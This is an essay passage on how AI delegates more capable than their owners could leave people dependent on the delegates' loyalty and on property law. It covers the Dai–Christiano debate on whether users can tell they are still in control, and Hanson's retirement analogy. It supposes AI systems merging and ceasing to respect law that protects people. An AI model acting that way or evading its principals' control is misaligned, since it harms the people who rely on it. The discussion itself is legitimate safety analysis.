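An AI delegate that can match a company's AI at everything will also manage the affairs of the person it acts for better than that person can. Suppose a shopkeeper's delegate orders the stock, sets the prices and files the taxes. At first it often asks the shopkeeper for advice, because the shopkeeper knows the customers. A few years later the shopkeeper's decisions mostly lose money, so the shopkeeper stops making them, and suppliers and customers wouldn't notice if the shopkeeper were gone.

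The shopkeeper still receives the profit, but only because the delegate is loyal, the shopkeeper legally owns the shop, and courts enforce that ownership. Complementary AI would have given the shopkeeper another protection, since the shop would have done worse without its owner. The shopkeeper loses that protection when the delegate is good enough to fend off every rival without the owner's help.

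Users can find it hard to judge whether an AI system is loyal to them. Dai objected to Christiano that an AI system deferring to its user's mistakes would lose to one that didn't. Christiano replied that users wouldn't give detailed orders, but would ask the AI to make money and keep them in control. He accepted, though, that users might be unable to tell whether they were in control. They would have to rely on other people or AI systems to check, and those would have to be loyal too.

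Robin Hanson is more hopeful about property and law. In a passage that Dai quotes, Hanson compares the future to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want neighbours who respect property rights. If machines keep peace among themselves with the same law they use with people, he argues, people could live comfortably on their savings for a long time. Dai replies that AI systems able to merge wouldn't need law to keep peace among themselves, so they would have no reason of their own to preserve it.

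Hanson's comparison works best while there are many powerful owners who don't trust each other. A company that relies on the courts to protect its data centres from rivals takes a risk if it weakens the law that protects the shopkeeper. It works less well if a few companies or a single government control most of the AI, because they can settle matters among themselves. The comparison also leaves out part of what keeps retirees safe today. Retirees vote, and the younger people who pay for their care, unlike AI systems, expect to grow old too.
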